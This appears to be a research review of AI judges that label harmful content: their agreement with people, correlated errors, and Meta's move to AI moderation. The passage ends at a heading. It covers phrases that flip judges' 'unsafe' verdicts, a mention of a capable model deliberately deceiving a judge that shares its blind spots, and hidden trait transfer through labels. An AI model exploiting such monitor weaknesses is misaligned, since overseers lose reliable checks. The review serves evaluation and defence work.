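Researchers often validate a judge on a sample with plenty of harmful items, because a random sample would contain few. The resulting figures don't apply to ordinary traffic. Suppose a judge mislabels 8% of harmful items and 8% of harmless ones. In a sample that is half harmful, raw agreement is 92% and kappa is 0.84. If the same judge labels 10,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful, it catches 92 of them and wrongly flags 792 harmless ones. Raw agreement is still 92%, but kappa falls to 0.17, and only about one flag in ten is correct.

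The same judge, with the same error rates, can have a different kappa on a balanced sample than in a working system, so the balanced-sample figure is not a reliable guide to agreement in use. This is equally true of a person with those error rates, so it is not a reason to prefer people over AI.

A random sample, by contrast, may contain too few harmful answers to measure how often the AI judge misses them. If one answer in 200 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 will contain about five harmful ones. Even if the judge catches all five, its true miss rate could be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, it would have to catch all of about 300 harmful answers, which would require a random sample of about 60,000.

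The samples in the table are tiny by that standard. *Chain of Risk* reports 1,600 scores, but they come from only 80 texts, each scored on 20 principles. The 20 scores for one text are related, since an answer that explains how to hurt someone is likely to do badly on both physical harm and legal compliance.

A sample can also make a judge look worse than it is. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI agents notice risks and act safely, deliberately included cases that had split its panel of five AI judges. The panel's most common verdict matched the human label on 76.5% of all 226 items and on 97.7% of those where the five judges agreed. Agreement would likely be higher than 76.5% in ordinary use, where unanimous cases are probably more common.

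### As good as another person

Many researchers argue that an AI judge is good enough once it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. There is no independent list of correct labels for harm, so the only available standard is human judgment, which varies from person to person. If replacing one labeler with an AI judge changes no more labels than replacing that labeler with a colleague, it is hard to see what the company has lost.

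I think agreement between AI and human judges is a good argument for replacing one labeler on one dataset, and some of the evidence supports it. In *Chain of Risk*, the AI judges agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other. Agreement is a weaker argument for replacing human labelers in general.

The human agreement used as a baseline for AI judges may itself be low. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested whether chatbots hold their position or give in when users attack it. Two people who labeled the same 30 items had a kappa of only 0.395, and the AI judge's kappas with them were 0.405 and 0.469, so the judge met the human-level standard. The paper concludes that the labels were ambiguous near the boundary and that the judge had no systematic fault. That may be right, but a judge can also pass this test because the instructions were confusing or the people were careless,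 since either would lower the human agreement it has to match.

The comparison can also favor the AI without anyone intending it. Researchers often measure a judge against the majority vote of several people, then compare the result with how often two individuals agree. Suppose every person is wrong on 20% of items, independently of the others, and so is the AI judge. Two people then agree on

0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items.

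A majority of three people is right more often than any one of them, on 89.6% of items, so the AI judge agrees with the majority on

0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 ≈ 74% of items.

The judge is exactly as accurate as each person, but it appears to beat the human baseline by six points. A fair test would measure how often the judge and a fourth person each agree with the same majority.

Small samples also make it easy to conclude that an AI judge agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. In the first test by Huang and colleagues, Claude's agreement with people was 2.2 percentage points lower than people's agreement with each other, but with 90 items, the margin of error on either figure is at least six points. In the larger second test, the gap was 4.5 points, and on flattery Claude agreed with people 70% of the time while people agreed with each other 90% of the time.

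The most serious difficulty is that a company replaces hundreds of labelers with a single model. A vote among several people cancels out some of their independent mistakes, but asking one AI judge three times may not help at all. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested whether models behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. Its AI judge labeled 500 responses twice and gave identical labels both times. That consistency makes an experiment easier to repeat, but it also means that a vote among the judge's repeated answers wouldn't correct its mistakes. Using several different models would help only if they don't share the same errors.

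### Agreement among models and among people

A benchmark of election posts lets us compare agreement between models, between people, and between models and people. For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 100,000 posts from X around the 2024 US election. Six language models marked each post for conspiracy, hate speech, speculation, sensationalism and satire. Thirty-four American crowdworkers labeled a random sample of 1,000 posts using the same definitions. The workers were labeling for research and had no power to remove posts.

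| Label | Kappa between two models | Kappa between two people | Kappa between one model and the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.56 to 0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.28 to 0.46 |
| Speculation | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.26 to 0.37 |

The models agreed with each other much more than people did. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign of stable, systematic labeling and a reason to use models as support tools. The labeling is stable, but on every label in the table, the models also agreed with each other more than with the people, so they shared some judgments that the human majority did not. When three models voted, they missed on average 36% of the posts that most of the human labelers called hate speech.

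A single model can also agree with itself across several prompts more than it agrees with people. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), three versions of the judge's prompt agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.75. The final labels agreed with a human rater on 72 of 104 responses, with a kappa of 0.57. There was only one rater, so the disagreements may have been the rater's mistakes. Still, agreement between AI judges can't replace checking them against people.

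Low agreement between people doesn't mean they were right, either. Before Wang and colleagues tightened their entry requirements, some workers had marked every label true or every label false. The remaining workers seem to have been more careful, but nobody trained them, and the researchers expect practice would raise their agreement.

### Who the labelers are

Some of the disagreement in the election study was linked to workers' politics. Workers further to the right were more likely to call a post hate speech and slightly less likely to call it speculation. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the link between ideology and labels was 0.17 for hate speech and 0.27 for speculation. Most other aspects of workers' backgrounds were more weakly linked to their labels.

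Wang and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers' labels vary with their demographics. This is probably true, but the study is too small to show how any particular group labels. Only three of the 34 workers were Republicans, and only six called themselves conservative or very conservative. The statistical tests used about 3,000 sets of labels, but each worker supplied about 88 of them, so one Republican with an unusually broad idea of hate speech could account for much of the difference between the parties.

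That weakness in the study also affects anyone who builds a dataset this way. With three labelers per post, the "human" answer depends on who took the task. Fourteen of the workers were Democrats and about 16 were independents, so an AI judge that matches their majority vote mostly matches Democrats and independents. A different pool would have given different answers, and the same AI labels might have agreed with them more or less often.

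When an AI judge replaces people, the labels still depend on the judge's own tendencies. A company can at least find out who its human labelers are, including their age and political party, and recruit others, but it can't look up those traits for an AI judge.

### When disagreement is noise and when it is information

Some disagreement is noise, because people get tired, misread a sentence or press the wrong key. Unclear rules add more. *IndicSafe* defined "safe" to include answers with an appropriate refusal, but it also had a separate "refusal" label, so two annotators could agree completely about a polite refusal and still label it differently. Fixing the definitions would remove that kind of disagreement without any loss.

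Other disagreements come from one person knowing something that the other doesn't. For *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), two doctoral researchers in computer science labeled harmful text. They sometimes disagreed because one didn't know an obscure offensive term. In other cases, such as some sexual content, both understood the text but differed on how severe it was. The first kind of disagreement has a right answer, which the better-informed person can supply, but the second is a difference in values that more information may not settle. The researchers discussed ambiguous cases and labeled them non-harmful.

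Experts can miss harm too. *MHSafeEval* includes examples of the kinds of harm its experts agreed on least. In one, a client admits to staying out late and skipping classes, and the AI counselor asks whether someone who wants to be a lawyer should behave like that. The annotators at first failed to recognize that the question blamed the client. A reviewer who correctly objected early on would have lowered the agreement score.

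Majority voting reduces random labeling errors, but it can also discard knowledge that only a minority of labelers have. Suppose three people label a post containing a coded slur that only one of them knows. The majority calls the post harmless, so an AI judge that misses the slur scores higher on agreement than a better judge that recognizes it.

A company can tell noise from real disagreement between labelers by asking the same people to label the same items again after a few weeks. If two labelers agree with each other about as often as each agrees with their own earlier labels, most of the disagreement is probably noise. If they are much more consistent with themselves than with each other, they see the items differently.

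It also helps to check whether disagreements cluster. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, native speakers checked 320 of the AI judge's labels in each language. They accepted about 96% in Hindi and 93% in Bengali but rejected 68 in Telugu. In all 68 cases, the judge had labelled the answer a refusal but the Telugu speaker thought the model had complied, and just four prompts accounted for 46 of them. Random errors would not cluster like this, so either the judge misread something about those answers or the reviewer had an unusual idea of refusal. A second Telugu speaker could find out which. Adding a second AI judge did not reveal the problem, because the two judges agreed at least as often in Telugu as in the other languages.

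The high agreement figures for Hindi and Bengali may be inflated because the reviewers saw the AI judge's label before giving their own verdict. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without examining it. Asking reviewers to label first would take little extra work.

In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people chose whether a system should allow, warn about, review or refuse each item, and they agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 decisions. The researchers sent all 4,032 disagreements to adjudication, along with 932 decisions on which the two people agreed but a separate AI assessment differed. Using an AI judge to check decisions on which people agree seems better than using it to replace one of the two labelers, because it can expose mistakes that both people made.

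When labelers disagree because their values differ, the label should preserve that disagreement. If one labeler in three considers a joke harmful, a company can record a soft label of 33% instead of rounding it down to zero, so the preference model learns that the case is contested. A soft label of 33% from an AI judge reflects the judge's own uncertainty, which may not match the share of people who would object.

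### Harms that nobody has labeled

A good validation study can justify replacing a human labeler with a particular AI judge for material similar to what the study tested, at least when only the average quality of the labels matters. Much of the evidence here comes from such studies, and the case for replacement is fairly strong for routine English-language content.

Small changes in the material can sharply reduce an AI judge's agreement with human experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median kappa of 0.78 across ten studies that compared the two. In one of these studies, Claude Opus 4.6 also had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts. Its kappa fell to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts, a drop that validation on the originals alone would not have revealed.

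Agreement studies can miss new kinds of harm, because they rely on human labels and people can only label what they notice. If the human and the AI both overlook a harm, their matching labels count as agreement. Such shared oversights are especially likely when both follow the same rules, as in *IndicSafe*, where the annotators' guidelines mirrored the judge's prompt.

The behavior that Huang and colleagues studied could easily have gone unnoticed. Suppose a chatbot tells a lonely user that it understands them better than anyone else. Under rules about hate speech and dangerous instructions, a person and an AI judge would both pass the answer, which would raise their agreement score. The researchers could measure the problem only after they had talked to psychologists and trust-and-safety staff and written rules against it.

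## Whether AI judges share the blind spots of the models they train

A second judge helps only as far as its errors are independent of the first one's, and even a moderate correlation removes most of the benefit. Suppose an AI judge misses 10% of harmful items and a person misses 20%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of harmful items. If their errors are correlated, the share that both miss is

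ab + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)),

where a and b are the two miss rates and r is the correlation. With r = 0.5, this comes to

0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 8%.

If an AI judge misses 100 of 1,000 harmful items, a person who misses 20% of harmful items would catch 80 of those 100, provided their errors are independent of the judge's. If the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.5, the person would catch only 20, even though their overall miss rate is still 20%. At a correlation of 0.67, the highest possible with these miss rates, the person would catch none.

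AI feedback replaces the human labeler with another model, often one closely related to the model being trained. In Google's 2023 comparison of human and AI feedback, for example, the judge and the chatbot were both versions of PaLM 2.

### Different models, same mistakes

Multiple-choice exams make shared mistakes easy to measure because each question has several wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

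Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. But shared mistakes matter in practice, whatever their cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, which was lower than the best single model's 90.5%.

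Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested AI judges on a task closer to harm labeling, choosing the better of two answers. They counted a choice as an error if it disagreed with the dataset's label. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, three of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each wrong about 29% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.60. Two of them would both be wrong on about 8% of pairs if their errors were independent, but with a correlation of 0.60 the figure is about 21%.

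A common summary of this overlap is the number of effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the number of judges and r is their average error correlation. It estimates how many independent judges would provide as much information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families. They judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct.

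| Judges | Material | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 300 safety pairs | 0.60 | 1.4 of 3 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 400 general pairs | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| Five smaller open models | 300 safety pairs | 0.29 | 2.3 of 5 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 1,000 sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |

When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Asking one model repeatedly is no better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), repeated votes from the same Qwen3 model had error correlations of at least 0.94, and using five votes instead of one raised one Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

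Some of this correlation may come from faulty labels. If a dataset contains a few wrong labels, three perfect judges will seem to make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels at random and found little change, but they used weaker judges, which make many errors of their own. GPT, Claude and Grok matched the labels on about 92% of the general pairs, so wrong labels could account for a good part of the other 8%.

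### Shared misses on harmful content

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) examined the misses of Jev, a commercial AI judge that gives the probability that an answer is harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 answers that people had labeled harmful, and it never confidently called a harmless answer harmful. Two other safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, had similar miss rates. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the same 30 answers and WildGuard missed 16, whereas each would have missed about 3 if its errors were independent of Jev's. By the formula at the start of this section, these counts imply a correlation of about 0.45, almost as high as in the example.

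The team used the AI judge Jev to train a chatbot and had people check some of its answers. Ten of the answers that Jev had confidently passed ended up labeled harmful, and two more capable judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one of them. But the two people who checked the answers often disagreed (their kappa was 0.21), and none of the ten was labeled harmful by both. The judges may have missed real harm, or these may have been borderline answers that people could reasonably pass.

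AI judges share some blind spots but not others. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven safety judges in Chinese. All seven missed most of the harmful answers written in one disguised form, but other weaknesses were specific to one judge. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges on the same chatbot answers. Their judgments were fairly close on violence and other obvious harms, but on advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most answers unsafe, unlike the others. A second AI judge could be useful for that kind of advice because it would expose the disagreement, although the study had no correct labels to show which judge was right.

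### Judges that favor their own answers

A judge that favors its own writing may overlook the faults in it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested this with medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, so the result can't simply be due to some models writing better answers. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, but Qwen still ranked them higher than the other judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were apparently responding to the text itself.

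Older measurements vary more. In *Play Favorites* (2025), the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, two weaker Claude models hardly did, and a small Llama model marked its own answers down. *UDA* (2025) reports self-preference from −38% to +90% on one set of questions. Judges may favor their own answers because they prefer text they find predictable, and a model's own writing is very predictable to it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) traces this explanation through earlier research.

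Self-preference is probably less harmful in AI feedback than these results suggest. The judge usually compares two answers from the same model, so a general bias toward that model's writing raises both scores and cancels out. But the judge still favors whichever answer sounds more like its own writing, which could pull the trained model toward the judge's style and faults.

Self-preference is a bigger problem when a judge scores one answer at a time or compares models from different companies. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from their own company. The judges accepted wrong answers that they would also have given.

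### Tone, apology and length

AI judges can also be swayed by an answer's tone. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges, most of them models from 2024. Each judge compared an answer with a copy that was identical except for an added apology, so the right verdict was a tie. One judge rated the apologetic copy safer almost every time, and most of the others also tended to favor it. One was nearly unaffected, and another favored the copy without the apology.

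The effect was smaller in realistic comparisons between two models' answers. Adding an apology to one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and the order of the answers changed it by up to 29. Length made almost no difference, although many people believe AI judges reward long answers. Earlier researchers may have found a bias toward length because their longer answers also contained more information.

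The judges that agreed most with people were not reliably the ones that resisted these cues. If safe answers in a test set usually contain an apology, a judge that only looks for apologies will score well. High agreement on that set would be weak evidence of how the judge handles a harmful answer that apologizes.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, ran a similar test on eight judges, including newer ones. They added fixed phrases to 600 otherwise unchanged answers. The most effective phrase turned 19.9% of one judge's correct "unsafe" verdicts into "safe", but only 0.4% of another's. Taking the majority of three verdicts from the weaker judge lowered its rate only to 18.2%, because it usually made the same mistake each time. Phrases that changed the tone without making a new claim reversed only about 2% of correct verdicts from the two most susceptible judges. One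 judge changed no more than 1.2% of its verdicts for any phrase, so this weakness is avoidable.

A capable model might also deceive its judge deliberately, and would have the best chance against a judge whose blind spots it shares.

### How training magnifies a consistent error

A bias that looks small in the labels can become large in the trained model. Suppose an AI judge has a slight weakness for a soothing phrase. When two answers are otherwise equally good, it picks the one with the phrase 62% of the time. The preference model then learns to score the phrase about 0.5 higher, since sigmoid(0.5) ≈ 0.62. If reinforcement learning runs all the way to its optimum, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, then

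new odds of the phrase = old odds × e^(score gap / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of e⁵ ≈ 148. A phrase that appeared in 1% of answers before training would appear in about 60% afterwards.

Suppose the labelers are just as unreliable but have no consistent taste for the phrase. Over 10,000 such comparisons, chance would rarely move their picks more than one percentage point from an even split. Even a 51% to 49% split would give a score gap of only 0.04 and raise the share of answers containing the phrase from 1% to about 1.5%. The exact figures don't matter much, because real training usually stops well short of the optimum and rewards many features at once. But a trained model can exploit a consistent preference far more than random noise.

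A bias shared by human labelers grows in the same way, as it did in Anthropic's evasive early model. But a large group of people will have some opposing biases, whereas a single AI judge applies the same bias to every label.

Lee, Moon and colleagues measured what happens to the blind spot of an AI judge, Jev, during training. They trained two small chatbots, built on Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using Jev's output directly as the reward. A separate AI judge counted the harmful answers that Jev confidently passed.

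When the reward was Jev's probability that an answer was harmless, these harms that Jev passed became rarer in all 11 runs. In the main Llama run, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful prompts. The harm that Jev could detect usually fell faster, so in most runs a growing share of the remaining harm was harm that it missed. This is still a good outcome, because users encounter less of both kinds.

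When the researchers instead turned the same judge's output into a yes-or-no reward, passed harms rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two Llama runs. This increase would not have shown up on a standard benchmark, where the share of successful attacks fell from 28.7% to about 16%. The probabilities may have worked better because they can differ between answers that get the same yes-or-no verdict. Soft labels had a similar advantage in Constitutional AI.

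The choice of judge also mattered. When WildGuard supplied the reward, the harmful answers it passed rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one of two runs, according to one reference judge's labels. The other reference judge's labels showed no clear change. Most of the additional answers began like refusals but then helped with the request. The second reference judge seldom flagged them, so it seems to have had much the same blind spot as WildGuard.

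All of these rates are probably too high. In a sample from two runs with the probability reward, human reviewers found only 13% of the answers that Jev had passed and the main reference judge had flagged to be harmful. The direction of the changes is more trustworthy than their size, but nobody checked the WildGuard result by hand.

### Traits that pass through labels

A labeling model may also pass on traits unrelated to the material it labels. This idea comes from research on subliminal learning, which *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) summarizes. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and have it write lists of numbers. They remove anything that refers to cats and train a "student" on the rest. If the student started as the same model as the teacher, it may come to prefer cats.

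*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI judge can pass a preference to the model it trains by choosing between texts, without writing any of them. The student wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt, and a judge that had been told to love a particular animal determined which list was preferred and which was rejected. Training on these choices made the student like the animal more, and reversing the labels made it like the animal less. In some cases a second round of training strengthened the effect. The judge and the student were copies of the same model.

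In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested scores instead of choices. They tried 48 combinations of student, judge, animals and type of text, and found transfer in 17. The effects were small. In those 17, the relative odds of the two animal names changed by roughly 2% to 18%. The animals that students actually named changed detectably in only two of the combinations the researchers checked. Judges told to love being rude or harsh also influenced one of the students, by up to one percentage point.

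Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family or was a larger model. A company could therefore reduce this risk by choosing an unrelated judge. Both teams also used an unusual scoring method, based on how likely the judge was to write the text itself. A judge that instead answers a question about harm may transfer less to the model it trains.

A person reading the number lists would not have noticed any of this, so human inspection of AI labels is unlikely to catch it. Human labels avoid the problem because the transfer seems to require two closely related models.

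### Human labelers share errors too

This evidence favors human labelers only if their errors overlap less than those of AI judges. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the panels of nine AI judges. The comparison is biased in people's favor because the majority view defined the correct answer, so a misconception shared by most people would count as correct.

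*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. The errors of three AI models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. The human range came from earlier research, so this comparison is loose as well. Still, both sources suggest that AI models' errors overlap more than people's.

A polite, well-organized answer might seem safer to people than it is because of the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality spreads to unrelated ones. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested AI judges for this effect by adding a friendly offer of further help to the end of an answer. The offer had little influence on most of the judges. They may resist this cue better than people do, but the researchers did not run the test on people.

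Labelers may also use AI themselves, like the GlobalLogic raters who reportedly had instructions to ask Gemini. It is unclear how many harm-labelers do this, but the effect on independence is easy to calculate. Take the person who misses 20% of harmful items and the AI judge that misses 10%, with independent errors. If the person starts copying the judge's verdict on a random half of the items, their own miss rate improves to

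0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%,

but the share of harmful items that both miss rises to

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%.

That is three times as many as before. A company that tracked only the labeler's accuracy would think the work had improved.

### What reduces shared errors

Using models from different companies helps less than expected. Hossain and colleagues found that the average error correlation on the general pairs was 0.42 for leading models from different companies, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the number of effective votes fell slightly, to 1.9.

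Mixing strong and weak judges did more to make their errors independent. Errors by leading models and smaller open models had a correlation of only 0.07 on the general pairs. But independence alone doesn't make a panel accurate, since random guesses also have independent errors. On the safety pairs, a panel of six leading models and five smaller ones was right 71.3% of the time, hardly better than the 71% that GPT, Claude and Grok averaged individually.

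Choosing judges with opposite biases is more promising. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined three judges partly because some preferred the first answer and others the second. This panel was less sensitive to superficial cues than the other panels they tried, though apologies and answer order still affected it.

Clear instructions made the largest measured difference. Zhou and colleagues tested a shorter rubric that told the judge to ignore tone and grade only harmful content. The judge that had changed 19.9% of its verdicts under the original instructions changed 1.7% under the new ones. The original instructions had already warned about the problem, so a warning alone was not enough. But better wording doesn't necessarily make judges more independent of each other. In Kohli's study, two rewordings of the prompt left the correlation almost unchanged, and asking the judges to reason step by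 step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46.

Adversarial testing, or searching for inputs that fool a judge, is cheap enough to do routinely. Zhou and colleagues spent less than $10 on theirs. When a new version of Jev came out, Lee, Moon and colleagues rescored 4,324 test items for 14 cents and found that the blind spot had barely changed, with 29 confident misses instead of 30. Such tests cover only harms that people have already labeled, so they need new material from human audits. They also have to continue during training, because the problem with the yes-or-no reward, which used the same judge as the probability reward, appeared only once a model began to learn from that reward.

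## What happened when platforms replaced reviewers with AI

In 2025 and 2026, Meta and TikTok gave AI more of their content moderation and cut many of their human moderators. This is the largest replacement of human reviewers that outsiders have been able to observe. It is only indirect evidence about AI feedback, because moderators act on users' posts, while harm labels are used to train a model. Labeling errors could also go unnoticed for longer than moderation errors, because a chatbot user who gets a bad answer can't tell that a wrong label helped cause it.

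Meta's human reviewers were in effect also making harm labels for the AI systems that took over their work. Meta trained its moderation models partly on decisions the reviewers had made in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarizes a *Financial Times* report.

### Meta's change to AI review

In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years, wherever they consistently outperformed its existing methods. It would also rely less on outside contractors, which have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said that in early tests, AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that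 no review team had caught. Meta said people would still play a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against account bans and reports to the police.

The *Financial Times* reported that by late June language models had taken over half of the reviews that used to go to people, and that Meta planned to raise this to 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year. The 90% refers to reviews, although the headline of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) applies it to staff.

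Meta also announced 8,000 layoffs in May, some of them in the integrity teams that deal with abuse, according to *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an article from APC, a digital rights network. It is unclear how many of the 8,000 reviewed content. Contractors were the first reviewers to lose work, because Meta did not renew its contracts with their employers.

Some employees thought Meta was rolling out AI moderation too fast. One insider said the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. In November, employees told *The Guardian* about "skeleton teams" and AI systems that often wrongly removed posts, particularly in languages other than English. One of them had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that the teams no longer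 existed, Harrison Dupré reports.

These sources are anonymous, and they have reason to be angry because their colleagues have just lost their jobs. But they also see failures that outsiders can't, and they can tell that a team is gone without judging the AI's accuracy.

Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional. It says that in its latest tests, the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations, and that users can still appeal. If those results are right, going back to human review would lead to more wrongful removals and leave more harmful posts up. Even if the employees' examples are all true, they don't show that the change was a bad idea, because human reviewers also removed harmless posts.

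Meta also has a reasonable case on languages. It says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. In some places there was already very little human review. Anti-Muslim posts in Sinhala spread on Facebook before deadly riots in Sri Lanka in 2018, and a consultancy hired by Meta found afterward that the company had only two people to review Sinhala content. Even an AI system with mediocre Sinhala could improve on that.

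### What the 13% leaves out

Meta's figure and its employees' complaints could both be accurate, because overall results can improve while some users are worse off. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 90 in widely spoken languages and 10 in less common ones. If an AI system reduces the 90 to 72 but increases the 10 to 15, the total falls by 13%, to 87, even though speakers of the less common languages face 50% more mistakes.

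Meta's statement also leaves out how serious the mistakes and the extra violations were. A simple tally would count removing a holiday photo and removing a human rights group's evidence as one mistake each. Finding 10% more violations is less impressive if most of the extra ones are spam and the system misses more death threats.

Many moderators work under quotas with little time for each post, so AI can outperform them more easily than it could outperform people with enough time and good training. Comparing AI with these moderators is fair when a company is deciding whether to replace its reviewers as they are now. But reformers want to improve reviewers' conditions first, and the comparison doesn't show whether AI would still do better after that.

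Meta ran these tests itself. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says it compares each system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before deployment and continues to monitor accuracy afterwards. Experienced reviewers are a sensible standard, but Meta has to keep some of them to produce evidence that AI can replace reviewers.

It's also unclear which model the 13% describes. Meta gave the same two figures in June, July and November, but by June it had told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Either the new model got exactly the same results, or Meta was repeating an older test. A result for Gemini would be weak evidence about Muse Spark, since AI judges vary so much in how well they agree with people.

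### Meta's figures before and after

Meta publishes two measures that cover the period of the change. Precision is the share of removed content that broke a rule. Prevalence is an estimate of how much of the content people see breaks a rule. The figures below come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) for the first half of 2026.

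| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, Facebook | over 90% (Q3 2025) | about 91% (mid-2026) |
| Precision, Instagram | over 87% (Q3 2025) | about 92% (mid-2026) |
| Prevalence of nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% (Q4 2025) | 0.07–0.08% (Q2 2026) |
| Prevalence of violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% (Q4 2025) | 0.20–0.21% (Q2 2026) |
| Prevalence of violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% (Q4 2025) | 0.14–0.15% (Q2 2026) |

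The share of Instagram removals that were mistakes fell from almost 13% to about 8% while AI was taking over much of the reviewing. This improvement in precision is the best evidence against the claim that Meta's moderation has broken down.

Precision is still a partial measure. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label samples of removed content in multiple languages, and the results cover most but not all of the company's enforcement. Precision doesn't count violations that Meta missed, because the samples contain only content it acted on. It also doesn't directly measure wrongful account bans, which many users complain about. The published figures are worldwide averages, so they can't settle the dispute about languages other than English.

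The new AI systems probably don't explain the whole improvement. Take 1,000 Instagram removals from before the change, 870 of them correct and 130 wrong. If AI had replaced human reviewers on all of them and matched Meta's test results, there would be 10% more correct removals (957) and 13% fewer wrong ones (113). Precision would then be

957 / (957 + 113) ≈ 89%,

not 92%. The calculation is generous to the new systems, since older automated tools already made many of these decisions.

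Another likely cause is that Meta changed its policy in January 2025 to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. By that August, it had already cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). A platform that leaves borderline posts alone will make fewer wrongful removals whether people or AI review the posts.

The prevalence figures are mixed. Meta credits language models with the fall in nudity on Facebook, but its measurements can move by that much for other reasons. In late 2025, for example, the figure for nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% because Meta had changed how it trained the reviewers who label the samples. Meta attributes the 2026 rise in violent content to real-world events. On Facebook, that rise mostly returned the figure to its third-quarter 2025 level of 0.19–0.20%.

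A change in how Meta measures harm may matter more for the human check. Meta said in March, in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), that AI tools were helping to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. If the AI that measures harm misses the same content as the AI that removes it, that content will be missing from the statistics too. Measured prevalence could then fall even if users were seeing just as much harmful content.

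Successful appeals are another possible measure, but they are misleading when AI also decides the appeals. Suppose 300 wrongly banned users appeal. Human reviewers would restore 240 accounts, but an AI judge that tends to repeat the original mistake would restore only 60. Reversals would fall by three-quarters, which looks like better enforcement even though just as many bans were wrong.

Meta also files transparency reports twice a year under the EU's Digital Services Act, but a company's own reports can't replace an outside check. A better test would be for outside reviewers to recheck random samples, in each language, of posts removed and posts left up before and after the change.

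### TikTok's cuts

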